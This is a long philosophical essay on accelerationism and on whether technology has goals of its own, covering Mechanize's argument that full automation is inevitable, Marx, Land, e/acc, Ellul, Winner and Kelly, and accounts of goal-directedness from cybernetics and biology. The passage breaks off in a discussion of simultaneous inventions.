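# Whether technological progress has goals of its own, and whether AI development can be separated from replacing humans

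## The two questions and where they come from

Accelerationism is a family of views holding that technological or capitalist change should speed up, or that nobody can stop it. Some accelerationists add that technological progress has a direction of its own and that people ought to serve it, even if it displaces them. Their position raises two questions: whether technology really has goals, and whether people can develop artificial intelligence without replacing themselves.

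Both questions underlie an argument published in October 2025 by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) asked whether to build AI agents that take over entire jobs or AI tools that help people with their work, and called this "a false choice". They argued that agents that replace workers outright will come in any case, because they are so much more useful than tools, and that we can only choose whether to hasten their arrival or wait for somebody else to build them. The three knew the field well, having come, according to Fortune, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress.

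Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to illustrate reasoning that they think covers virtually every job. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be there to use it, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners. But a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, without any cleaners.

They argue separately that full automation would be good for people because it would bring material abundance, medical cures, and much longer lives for billions of people now living. This argument does not rely on automation being inevitable, so a reader can accept either claim without the other. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, rejects the claim of inevitability and replies that society can still choose which technologies to advance first. *Human agency at stake*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, likens the founders' outlook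 to a peasant's certainty that feudalism will last, but agrees with them that people discover the order of inventions rather than design it.

### Direction, goal and worth

Arguments of this kind often mix three claims. The first is that technology has a direction, meaning that technologies appear and spread in a regular pattern whether or not anyone intends it. The second is that this direction is a goal, meaning an end state that a system tends to reach from different starting points and return to after a disturbance. The third is that the goal is worth serving, so people have a reason to help bring it about.

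A car can show how each claim may hold while the next fails. A car with misaligned wheels pulls to the left on every road. That is a direction, but the car has no destination, and if the driver steers it back to the middle, it starts drifting again from there. A self-driving car with an address entered has a goal in the sense just given, because it takes another route if a street is blocked and reaches the same address from a different starting point. But the address may be wrong. If the last passenger entered a dentist's address and the current passengers want to go to the beach, the car's persistence gives them no reason to go to the dentist.

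The same gaps appear in the Mechanize argument. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now. If they are right, technology has a direction. They also make a stronger claim, that full automation will arrive despite interference, when they compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers are in its way. To support this, they need evidence about what happened when governments tried to block a technology, as well as evidence about the order in which inventions arrived. Even if full automation is certain, that gives nobody a reason to speed it up. The founders' reason for doing so is the cures and abundance they expect it to bring.

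Philosophers would say that this reason gives automation instrumental value, meaning that it is worth having for what it brings about. Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Someone who values technology instrumentally should change course if it stops benefiting people, while someone who gives it final value could keep pursuing it anyway.

### What "replacing humans" can mean

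The word "replace" is equally ambiguous. In the Mechanize essay, it concerns tasks and jobs, and the contrast is between augmentation, where a person uses AI to do a task better or faster but is still needed, and automation, where the task no longer requires a person.

Machines can also replace people in making decisions. Software that sets a delivery driver's route, shifts and targets makes choices that a manager or the driver used to make, though the driver still has a job. People can also stop working and keep their say in decisions. A pensioner does no paid work but votes, owns property and can complain to a member of parliament, and a fully automated economy could in principle leave everyone in that position. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) agrees with critics that machines already make decisions for people, but answers that material abundance more than makes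 up for it. A handover, in which people deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over society's decisions, would go much further than software that sets routes and shifts.

Finally, AI might replace humanity altogether. The AI researcher Rich Sutton expects intelligent machines soon and has said that they "could displace us from existence". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) reports that he is less alarmed than many because he regards such machines as humanity's offspring. Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with AI would be acceptable or good.

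An argument about one kind of replacement does not settle the others. The room-cleaning example, if it works, shows that robots will clean rooms, but not who will govern the people who live in them. The Mechanize founders plainly expect those people to be alive and enjoying the results. One kind of replacement may still lead to another. Workers whom nobody needs have less bargaining power, and many small losses of that sort could add up to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence without any single seizure of power. Whether that would happen is a factual question about institutions, and defining "automation" does not settle it.

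### A short history of accelerationism

The branches of accelerationism differ on whose ends acceleration should serve. Marx, the left accelerationists of the 2010s and Andreessen want it to serve humans. Nick Land does not, and the founding notes of effective accelerationism (e/acc) give humans no special standing.

Karl Marx is the usual starting point. In *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech he gave in Brussels in January 1848, he backed free trade because he thought it would hasten social revolution. In February 1858 he wrote the notes on machinery now known as the "Fragment on Machines". *Marx against Marx* explains that this title goes back to an Italian translation of 1964.

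In *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx starts with the division of labour. Owners break skilled work into simpler and simpler operations until a machine can perform them. The skill is now built into the machine, and the worker keeps his job but becomes a "watchman and regulator" beside a process that sets his pace. Owners do this to get more surplus labour out of the working day. But the better they succeed, the less labour production needs, while capitalism still measures wealth by labour time. Marx thought this contradiction would cause the system to break down. If workers then took possession of the surplus, everyone could use the hours saved for artistic and scientific development.

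So Marx did see a direction in machinery and something like a goal behind it, since he wrote that for capital, value alone is "the end in itself". He saw no reason to serve that goal. He also insisted that machinery and capital are different things, and that machines would still be useful once they were no longer capital, so people could go on using the looms without serving the purpose for which owners had installed them.

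In 1972 the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari gave the later movement its slogan. Their book *Anti-Oedipus* describes capitalism as dissolving old customs, loyalties and borders, which they called deterritorialization, and then setting up new constraints in their place. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path might be the opposite, and wrote that one should "accelerate the process". Steven Shaviro argues in *No Speed Limit* that later readers took the passage out of context, and that Deleuze and Guattari were not urging a violent acceleration of markets for its own sake.

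Nick Land, a British philosopher, did urge something close to that. In the 1990s he and his group, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, mixed Deleuze and Guattari with cybernetics, rave music and cyberpunk fiction. Land kept Deleuze and Guattari's account of how capitalism dissolves things but, as Shaviro points out, ignored their account of how it builds new constraints. *Notes on Blacceleration* (Dean, 2017) takes as an epigraph his best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) described capitalism as a runaway feedback loop with mankind as its "temporary host" and wrote that "its only purpose is itself". He also called the process inherently nihilistic, with no meaning beyond its own growth. That is an odd basis for a recommendation, and Land gives very little reason for anyone to help the process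 along. Mostly he says that it cannot be stopped and that objections come too late.

Shaviro finds the first use of "accelerationism" in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) by Benjamin Noys, an opponent of the idea, while the blog essay *Nowhere Fast* traces the term to arguments among bloggers in the late 2000s. Noys applied it to French thinkers of the 1970s who hoped to defeat capitalism by radicalising it. An e-flux essay on accelerationist aesthetics quotes him summarising their attitude as "the worse the better".

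Left accelerationism tried to rescue the idea from both Land and that description. In May 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They wrote that Land "confuses speed with acceleration", because capitalism moves fast but only along lines that profit allows. Their evidence was patent wars, a succession of slightly better consumer gadgets, and the failure of John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that working time would fall to three hours a day. They wanted the left to take over the existing infrastructure of production, finance and logistics and have it "repurposed towards common ends", with the aim of "collective self-mastery". They thought this would take planning, economic modelling and political power, because technology was necessary for social change but never sufficient. One of their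 precedents was Project Cybersyn, Chile's experiment in running an economy with the help of computers, which they admitted had failed.

This programme depends on Marx's distinction between machines and capital, which Land attacked. He called the separation of capitalism from technological acceleration "wholly artificial", because anything able to keep society accelerating "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This argument is weak because it defines capital as whatever can keep society accelerating. That makes socialist acceleration impossible by definition, and a definition cannot show what a differently organised economy would do with the same machines. Shaviro raises a better objection. He agrees with Williams and Srnicek that technologies outgrow the purposes they were first built for. But if owners cannot hold technology to their purposes, planners will have trouble too, and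 he doubts that anyone can achieve the "maximal mastery" the manifesto calls for.

Left accelerationism did not last long as a movement. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds few people on the left who still claim the label. He sees it instead in the technology industry and among some on the violent far right, who use "accelerationism" for attacks meant to inflame social conflict. The far-right usage has little in common with theories of technology beyond the word.

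The revival there began with a post on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the public launch of effective accelerationism (e/acc) to May 2022, when Guillaume Verdon announced it under the name Beff Jezos. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which makes all three claims about technology. They derive a direction from thermodynamics, arguing that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy. They turn this direction into a goal by calling it the "will of the universe", and into something to serve by saying that e/acc "aims to follow" that will. They also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the intelligence they want to spread need not be human.

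The Foundation for American Innovation essay expresses a "philosophical affinity" with e/acc and accepts much of its physics, but rejects deriving an "ought" from an "is". It argues that accelerationists still have to explain what everyone is accelerating towards. It also suggests that most people who adopt the e/acc label are probably just optimists who expect AI to remain a tool for humanity.

Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote for that larger audience. His manifesto of October 2023 lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints" and borrows Land's phrase "the techno-capital machine". Land describes humanity as the machine's host, but Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us" and looks forward to a human population of 50 billion or more. He denies that technology will make workers unnecessary, relying on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone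 who is best at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined". Two years later Barnett and colleagues, who were just as keen on rapid progress, wrote that the course of civilisation was already fixed and that human labour would become obsolete.

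## What it would mean for technology to have goals

Barnett and colleagues compared humanity to a stream. Hardly anyone thinks that water is trying to reach the valley floor, but a stream does seem to have that goal, since water poured out anywhere on the hillside ends up there and a dam only delays it. Either having a goal takes more than reliably ending up in the same place, or having one is more ordinary than it sounds. Engineers, biologists and philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1940s, and four of their accounts bear on technology.

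### Four accounts of having a goal

The earliest account came out of an attempt to shoot down aircraft during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that narrow the gap between where they are and where they are heading. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this idea into a definition, under which an object pursues a goal if it is heading for some final condition and the remaining gap controls what it does next. Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback.

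Rosenblueth and colleagues give a torpedo that homes in on a ship as an example of a machine with a goal. It picks up signals from the ship and steers to reduce its error. A clock does not qualify, although a clockmaker built it for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position. Nor does a gun, since somebody can fire it at random. So a machine can serve its owner's purpose without having one of its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues also set aside positive feedback, in which a system's output adds to its input instead of correcting it, as in some amplifiers. Land pictures capitalism as a runaway loop in which growth feeds on growth. This is positive feedback, so it has no error to correct and therefore, on this account, no goal.

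The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a test for goals that would work without examining a system's inner workings. He proposed two signs, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) illustrates both with human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water whether someone has just drunk a litre or run a race, because the kidneys take water out and the muscles release it.

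A marble in a bowl also shows both signs, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim. Nagel did not think a marble has goals, so he added that the forces disturbing a system and the forces restoring it must be independent, except for the way the system itself connects them. His example was a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and throttle the steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The engine therefore keeps a steady speed because of how somebody put it together, not through the laws of nature alone.

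Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that this repair fails, because the marble's return also depends on how the marble and bowl are put together and stops if someone smashes the bowl. Extra complexity does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, then one with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it, and eventually a contraption whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. None of them has any more of a goal than a plain pendulum.

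Bedau thinks the marble and bowl have no goal because nobody benefits from what they do. If they are an animal's organ of balance, or a person uses them to check whether a table is steady, they become part of a system with a goal, even though the marble rolls exactly as before. A drawback of this answer is that deciding whether something has goals requires deciding what can be better or worse off. Bedau includes people, animals and even plants, but not the whirlpool in a draining bath, which needs a supply of water to keep going but has no interests. On this view, technology could have goals of its own only if it had interests of its own.

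McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, allow more things to have goals. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so even a marble could have a very small amount of it. They argue that the guidance comes from large structures surrounding the thing that has the goal, which they call fields. A torpedo can find a ship from many positions because the ship's noise fills the water around it. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball straight away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges their theory as an artefact model of living things, an objection that has less force when the theory is applied to artefacts.

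Okasha doubts that any test of outward behaviour can identify which things have goals. A salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, so an animal can pursue a goal that no longer exists and cannot send it signals. He thinks the most promising common feature of goal-directed behaviour is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. If the supposed examples share no such state, he would conclude that people project goals onto nature.

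A torpedo's purpose is to hit ships, even when its battery is dead and it is not pursuing anything. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explains such purposes, which it calls proper functions, by a thing's history instead of its present behaviour. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did some job, and it exists because they did it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped to spread the genes for hearts by pumping it. A diseased heart keeps that function. Rain clouds water fields but have no purpose, since no cloud exists because earlier clouds watered fields.

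Millikan accepts that if an accident assembled an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have the wrong history. She compares her definition to the discovery that water is H2O, rather than offering it as a description of how people use the word "function", and applies it to tools, words and customs as well as organs. Beth Preston agrees that artefacts have proper functions but argues, in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, that fitness has no cultural counterpart. A loom, for example, has no offspring, and the next one exists because somebody decided to build it. Preston also argues that selection is the wrong guide to function even in biology, and would look instead at how people reproduce and use things.

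A function is also different from a goal. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Even when something has both, they can differ. Some plankton move up and down during the day with the goal of keeping the light around them roughly constant, but the function of this movement is probably to avoid predators.

Daniel Dennett asked instead when it is useful to treat something as having a goal. *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone could work out a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but an opponent usually does better by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance, and he later held that anything people can reliably predict this way really has beliefs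 and desires.

Even a thermostat can be described as having goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett spells out such a description, in which the thermostat closed the switch because it wanted the room at 65 degrees, perceived that the room was colder, and thought the switch would help. He proposes a "unity condition" for when such descriptions are worth using. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. Saying that it wants food shows what all those episodes have in common, which a description of its nerves and muscles would not. By that standard, there is little need to attribute wants to a thermostat, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

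The intentional stance can also mislead. Okasha gives the example of Portia spiders, which seem to plan their routes to prey, even taking detours that put it out of sight. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

### A thermostat, a lineage, a market and technology

The verdicts on the four systems vary a good deal.

| | Corrects its errors by feedback | Reaches the same end from many starts and after disturbance | Has a function from a history of copying | Talk of wanting improves predictions |
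|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, even when broken | Barely |
| Biological lineage | Only loosely | Sometimes | No, but its organs do | Sometimes |
| Market | Often, though not in a bubble | Often | Perhaps, as a custom | Seldom |
| Technology as a whole | No | Possibly | No, but single devices do | Nobody has shown it |

A thermostat is a simple example of a machine with a goal. If someone opens a window, the heating comes on and the room returns to 65 degrees. Keeping the room at that temperature is literally the thermostat's goal, and it has that goal because somebody turned a dial. People can therefore still have the power to choose a machine's goal.

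It is harder to tell whether a lineage has a goal. White-throated rails from Madagascar colonised the island of Aldabra, where they probably had no predators, and lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and drowned the flightless birds. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar recolonised it and again lost flight. By Nagel's signs this looks like a goal, and according to field theory, the island's ecology steered the birds much as a ship's noise steers a torpedo. Okasha says that Darwinism rules out treating evolution itself as goal-directed, although the organisms it produces are. The case for his view is that nothing in the lineage registered how far the birds were from flightlessness. Similar birds met similar conditions twice, and if there had been cats on the island, the result would probably have been different.

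In a market for wheat, a bad harvest raises the price, farmers plant more, and the price comes down again. This error correction can overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, turns back too hard each time and finally misses it. Pig farmers have produced similar swings by basing how many pigs they breed on last year's price. In a housing bubble the feedback is positive, because rising prices attract buyers who push them up further. Even when prices settle, nobody has set their level, and a change in taste or weather moves it.

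McShea and Babcock offer a better view, in which markets and advertising are "economic fields" that partly guide what individuals do. In their torpedo example, the market corresponds to the noise in the water, and buyers and sellers to the torpedoes. Millikan's account differs because it allows customs to have proper functions. If towns copied the weekly market from one another because it let people trade, then trade is what weekly markets are for. But we can't infer from this where prices are heading.

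Technology as a whole has the weakest claim to having a goal, because no part of it compares the present stock of inventions with a target and acts on the difference. If a disaster destroyed every chip factory, companies would rebuild them because they would still have customers, so the companies would be making the correction, not technology. The best case for a goal rests on Nagel's signs of goal-directedness. Inventors working apart have often arrived at the same device, and output tends to recover after wars. But it is unclear what end state this recovery would be towards, since "more technology" is not something that could be reached and then maintained. Someone who counts a return to the earlier path of growth as persistence can call technology goal-directed to some degree, but in a sense that also applies to a marble.

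Technology as a whole fails Millikan's test for a simpler reason, which is that there is only one of it, and nobody copied it from an earlier one because of what that one did. Individual devices do pass. Casinos keep buying slot machines that hold players at the screen, so holding players there is one of the machines' functions. A computer worm exists because earlier copies reproduced, and it can keep spreading after its author has lost interest, so on Millikan's account it may have a function that serves nobody. Bedau would deny that the worm has a goal of its own, because it cannot be better or worse off.

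### Ellul and the one best way

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, gave one of the most thorough accounts of technology that directs itself. His subject in *The Technological Society* (1954) is what he called technique, meaning every method that people have worked out rationally and that is the most efficient available, in any area of life. Assembly lines are technique, but so are advertising, filing systems and police work. Ellul thought people had already noticed that modern technique is rational and artificial. He added six further characteristics:

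- Automatism. Once people can measure rival methods against each other, the most efficient one wins, and the engineer who "chooses" it is only reading off a result.
- Self-augmentation. Each improvement makes others possible, so technique grows faster and faster through small contributions from people who plan nothing larger, and it does not go back.
- Monism. Techniques form a single whole, and nobody can keep the good uses and throw away the bad.
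- Linkage. One technique calls for the next, as factory machinery called for new kinds of transport, finance and management.
- Universalism. Technique spreads to every country and every part of life.
- Autonomy. Politics, economics and morality no longer set limits to technique and have to adapt to it.

Self-augmentation and universalism describe a direction, but none of the six characteristics is a goal, and Ellul did not think technique had one. In *The Technological System* (1977) he argued that technique develops out of what is already possible, driven by prior causes and not toward any end. His account therefore doesn't support accelerationists who want technology to have a goal, and he also thought the whole process was a disaster for human freedom.

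Automatism comes closest to error correction, because engineers do compare methods and drop the worse ones. But efficiency is a ratio of outputs to inputs, and somebody has to decide which ones to measure. The most efficient way to heat a house may be the one that uses the least fuel, money or work, and these can be three different systems.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed how much depends on that decision in their study of the bicycle, part of *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). In the 1870s the standard machine was the high-wheeler, with pedals fixed to an enormous front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and rather dangerous. Women in long skirts and older men mainly saw a risk of falling. Because these groups had different problems, they had different ideas of what would be an improvement. When John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in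 1888, he offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and thought the tyre looked ridiculous, but once people using it began to win races, they regarded it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker describe the invention of the safety bicycle, the low-wheeled machine with a chain, as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898.

Nobody could have ranked the bicycle designs of the 1870s by efficiency without first deciding what a bicycle was for. So Ellul's automatic choice can operate only after people have agreed on a measure of efficiency. The study does not prove that cyclists could have settled on any design at all. They did settle on one, and most people have ridden much the same machine ever since. A determinist could say that the arguments only delayed the best design. Pinch and Bijker would reply that it became the best design for everyone only once the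 groups' problems had converged.

In a foreword to the American edition, Ellul replied to readers who called him a fatalist. He wrote that he was describing how societies behave as a whole, and that the course of things could change through a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people seeing the danger and asserting their freedom. This last possibility makes his claim much weaker than "autonomy" suggests, because technique then stays on course only while too few people see the danger and act.

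### Heidegger and Feenberg

Martin Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) is about something different from Ellul's work, though readers often group the two writers. Heidegger thought the essence of modern technology was a way the world appears to people, which he called *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing." Under enframing, everything appears as stock, available to order. In his example, an old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine and left the river as it was, while a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water power. Even the view is stock for the holiday industry. Heidegger thought that people were becoming stock too, and mentioned the phrase "human resources" as a sign of it.

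Enframing has no goal under any of the four accounts. It is a way of seeing things, so it has no final condition to reach and no errors to correct. Heidegger said that people had not simply chosen it, but he denied that it was a fate that compels them. His essay is more useful for understanding accelerationists than for supporting them. It suggests why someone might think the amount of energy captured is an obvious measure of success, even though seeing a river as a source of energy is only one way of seeing it.

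The philosopher Andrew Feenberg complained in *Questioning Technology* (1999) that Heidegger writes so abstractly that he cannot tell electricity from atom bombs. Feenberg prefers to study how people settle on particular designs, such as the boilers of American steamboats. Exploding boilers killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when safety rules were first proposed, and 1852, when they took effect. Boat owners had preferred cheaper boilers. The new rules required manufacturers to build boilers with thicker walls and safety valves, and engineers came to think of these features as simply part of a proper boiler. Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for a social choice that has become a technical standard in this way.

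An engineer who picks the most efficient boiler today chooses among boilers that meet a standard won in a political fight. This is a strong objection to Ellul because the measure behind the "one best way" may come from politics, even when engineers no longer notice. It is a weaker objection to Heidegger. In *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?* (2000), Iain Thomson replied that by "essence" Heidegger meant a historical way of understanding things, which can change, rather than a fixed property that all machines share. If Thomson is right, the boiler example does not count against Heidegger, because people can still treat a river as stock to be ordered up when needed, even if the boats on it are safe.

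### Winner and goals that follow the equipment

The American political theorist Langdon Winner came closer to a literal claim about goals. *Autonomous Technology* (1977) introduced the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. An organisation that already has a tool, for example, looks for a purpose that will keep it busy. According to Winner, large technical systems do this by controlling their markets, influencing the agencies meant to regulate them, looking for a mission to match their capabilities, encouraging the needs they serve, and finding or creating a crisis to justify expansion.

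Suppose an electricity company has built more power stations than its customers need. It may advertise electric heating, then offer discounts, then lobby for a building code that favours electricity. The company has a sales target, notices when it falls short and tries another method when one fails. Its managers also represent the target to themselves, which is the feature Okasha looked for. This is a goal on nearly any of the four accounts. It may not belong to any single person, since the target stays when managers leave.

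But it is the company's goal. The power stations matter because somebody borrowed money to build them and wants a return. If the owners wrote off the loss, the pressure to find new uses for the electricity would ease, though the turbines would not change. Reverse adaptation therefore supports a claim about organisations with expensive equipment, but gives no reason to think that the equipment has aims. The claim still matters, because it means that "people choose their goals and technology serves them" can be false in practice even if machines want nothing.

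Winner also objected, in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), that studies like Pinch and Bijker's follow the groups that had a say in a design and overlook people whom nobody consulted. He added that such studies rarely examine what a technology does to society after its design has settled. He was right about the second point, at least for their study of the bicycle, which mostly explains how the design came about. But it does not follow that the design was aiming at its later effects.

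### Kelly's technium and Leo Marx's objection

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made the boldest claim. He uses "technium" for the whole connected system of technology, including culture, law and institutions, and thinks it is starting to become independent of the people who made it. In his view, it wants what life wants: more efficiency, opportunity, emergence, complexity, diversity, specialisation, ubiquity, freedom, mutualism, beauty, sentience, structure and evolvability.

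Kelly says that the technium's wants are tendencies or urges rather than conscious wishes, more like the drifting of a simple sea creature in search of a mate. On that definition, he is mostly claiming that technology has a direction. One of his examples, a robot that looks for a wall socket when its battery runs low, does pass every test in the table. But the robot's goals don't show that the technium has any, because a whole can lack the goals of its parts, as a traffic jam lacks its drivers' goal of getting home.

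Kelly's list is hard to test. Every item begins with "increasing", so there is no end state, and the most that anyone could look for is recovery after a setback. In the early 2010s phone buyers could choose among half a dozen operating systems, but soon nearly every new phone ran one of two, and the others did not recover. That might count against a want for diversity, though Kelly could answer, correctly, that the number of apps grew rapidly. With thirteen wants and the whole of technology to search, almost any change will satisfy at least one of them. It is therefore difficult to name an invention that the list rules out, whereas a chess player who assumes that the computer wants to win can rule out most of its moves.

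The American historian Leo Marx thought the trouble started with the word "technology". In "Technology: The Emergence of a Hazardous Concept", he traced how recently people began to speak of technology in general, and concluded that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Schneider, in *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”*, quotes the essay's last paragraph, where Leo Marx argues that belief in technology as the main force in history relieves citizens of difficult decisions and leaves them feeling powerless. Schneider sees this in his students and advises them to avoid the word and name the particular system they mean. He also describes "innovation amnesia", in which people forget existing rules when something new appears, as when Uber got round taxi regulations because it was an app.

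Kelly partly answers this criticism in his book. He grants that history and human choice shape the technium along with its inner tendencies, and says that people can choose the character of a technology even when its arrival is inevitable. But Leo Marx's main point still holds. If people make the choices, and the inner tendencies are patterns in what people build, it is unclear what else could have goals.

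Public talk about AI often takes the same form. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses a video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders from October 2025 as its main example. The article criticizes Sanders for presenting AI as a force acting on society from outside, when most scholars of technology hold that society shapes technology. It argues that people who see AI this way settle for "guardrails" against its excesses and give up on designing a humane "motor" for it. It also quotes a later essay in which Winner observed that most people outside academic circles think they must "scramble to catch up" with technical developments. The criticism is a little unfair to Sanders, who speaks loosely about what AI will do but also names the multi-billionaires who stand to gain and proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

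### What is literal and what is shorthand

Some claims about technology and goals are literally true. Torpedoes and thermostats have goals, and so does an AI agent that rewrites its program when a test fails and tries a different approach if that fails too. Artefacts have functions, including some that their users would reject if asked. Organisations also have goals, which can change to suit their equipment. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set targets for chips years ahead and identified problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, so that companies and universities could work on them. Chips got smaller partly because of these explicit targets, which engineers had written and could revise.

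"Technology wants" and "AI demands" are shorthand for what people want, and a reader can usually reword such phrases to name those people. For example, "AI needs more electricity" becomes "these companies want to run more data centres, and they want someone to build power stations". The reworded version shows who might be asked to pay and who could refuse.

Leo Marx's advice to put the people back in has a limit, however. Sometimes this does not explain the result, because none of those people wanted it. Every company in an industry may automate because it fears that the others will, and all of them may regret where this leads. That outcome is no more a goal than a traffic jam is, but it can be just as hard for a single company to escape. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that competition can give technology a direction in this way, without technology having goals of its own.

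## Does technology follow one path?

Competition could give technology a direction and still leave people plenty of choice about what to build. Barnett and colleagues think people have very little choice. Their argument has four premises:

- Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses.
- An invention follows soon after its prerequisites, and several people often make it independently.
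- Societies that have had no contact with each other develop the same basic technologies.
- Governments fail when they try to block a technology that gives its users large and quick advantages.

Whether technology follows one path depends a lot on what counts as the same technology. Societies may converge on a function without converging on a design, a date or a use. For example, two countries may both learn to get energy from uranium, but thirty years apart and with different reactor designs. One may put its reactors in submarines while the other uses them to light cities.

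### What a technology tree fixes

Inventions depend on earlier ones, an idea that games made familiar. In *Civilization*, a 1980 board game and later a computer game by Sid Meier, players advance along a branching "tech tree" from primitive tools to spacecraft. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* describes an attempt to draw the real tree. Its author searched Wikipedia and other sources for inventions that gave people a new capability, dated each by its first practical version, and recorded which earlier inventions it built on. The tree now has more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections.

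A tree like this rules out some orders of invention but allows many others. Carts and wheelbarrows both need the wheel, but neither needs the other. Carts came thousands of years earlier, but wheelbarrows could have come first.

That gap also shows that an invention can be possible long before anybody makes it. Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4 as a quick arrival, because OpenAI trained it in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available. The hourglass took much longer. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and people in the Middle East were blowing glass 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, when Europe already had mechanical clocks.

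Crawford (2022) points out in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. People with water clocks may not have had much use for an hourglass, whereas companies were already spending heavily on language models in 2020. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that the demand for AI came from decisions that could have gone differently. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, donors funded OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks decisions like these brought advanced AI decades closer. Even if that is right, somebody else might still have built much the same thing later without them.

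A technology tree drawn in hindsight also records only the route that people took, which may not have been the only one possible. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the rotating mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera that could photograph Venus crossing the sun. His device inspired a "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera. The tree therefore has a line from revolvers to films, but somebody could surely have invented a movie camera without a revolver. The tree's author does not think anyone can use it to predict the next big technology.

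### Counting simultaneous discoveries

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical device. Barnett and colleagues think cases like these show that inventions arrive almost spontaneously once the conditions are right.

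Sociologists have been collecting cases of independent invention for a century. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas used histories of science to list nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In *Social Change* (1924), Ogburn argued that inventors draw on a stock of materials and ideas in their culture, and that this stock makes inventions inevitable. Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases in 1961. He also noticed that people had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for centuries.

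These lists show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often, because Ogburn and Thomas looked for inventions with several inventors instead of sampling all inventions and checking what proportion had more than one. Famous inventions are also more likely to be listed, because historians and patent lawyers have searched for Bell's rivals but not for those of whoever designed an obscure valve. Compilers also have to decide how similar two inventions must be to count as the same. Edison and Joseph Swan both invented "the light bulb", but a more detailed description might fit only one of their bulbs. Broad descriptions produce more matches, so the lists are better evidence of convergence on functions than on designs.

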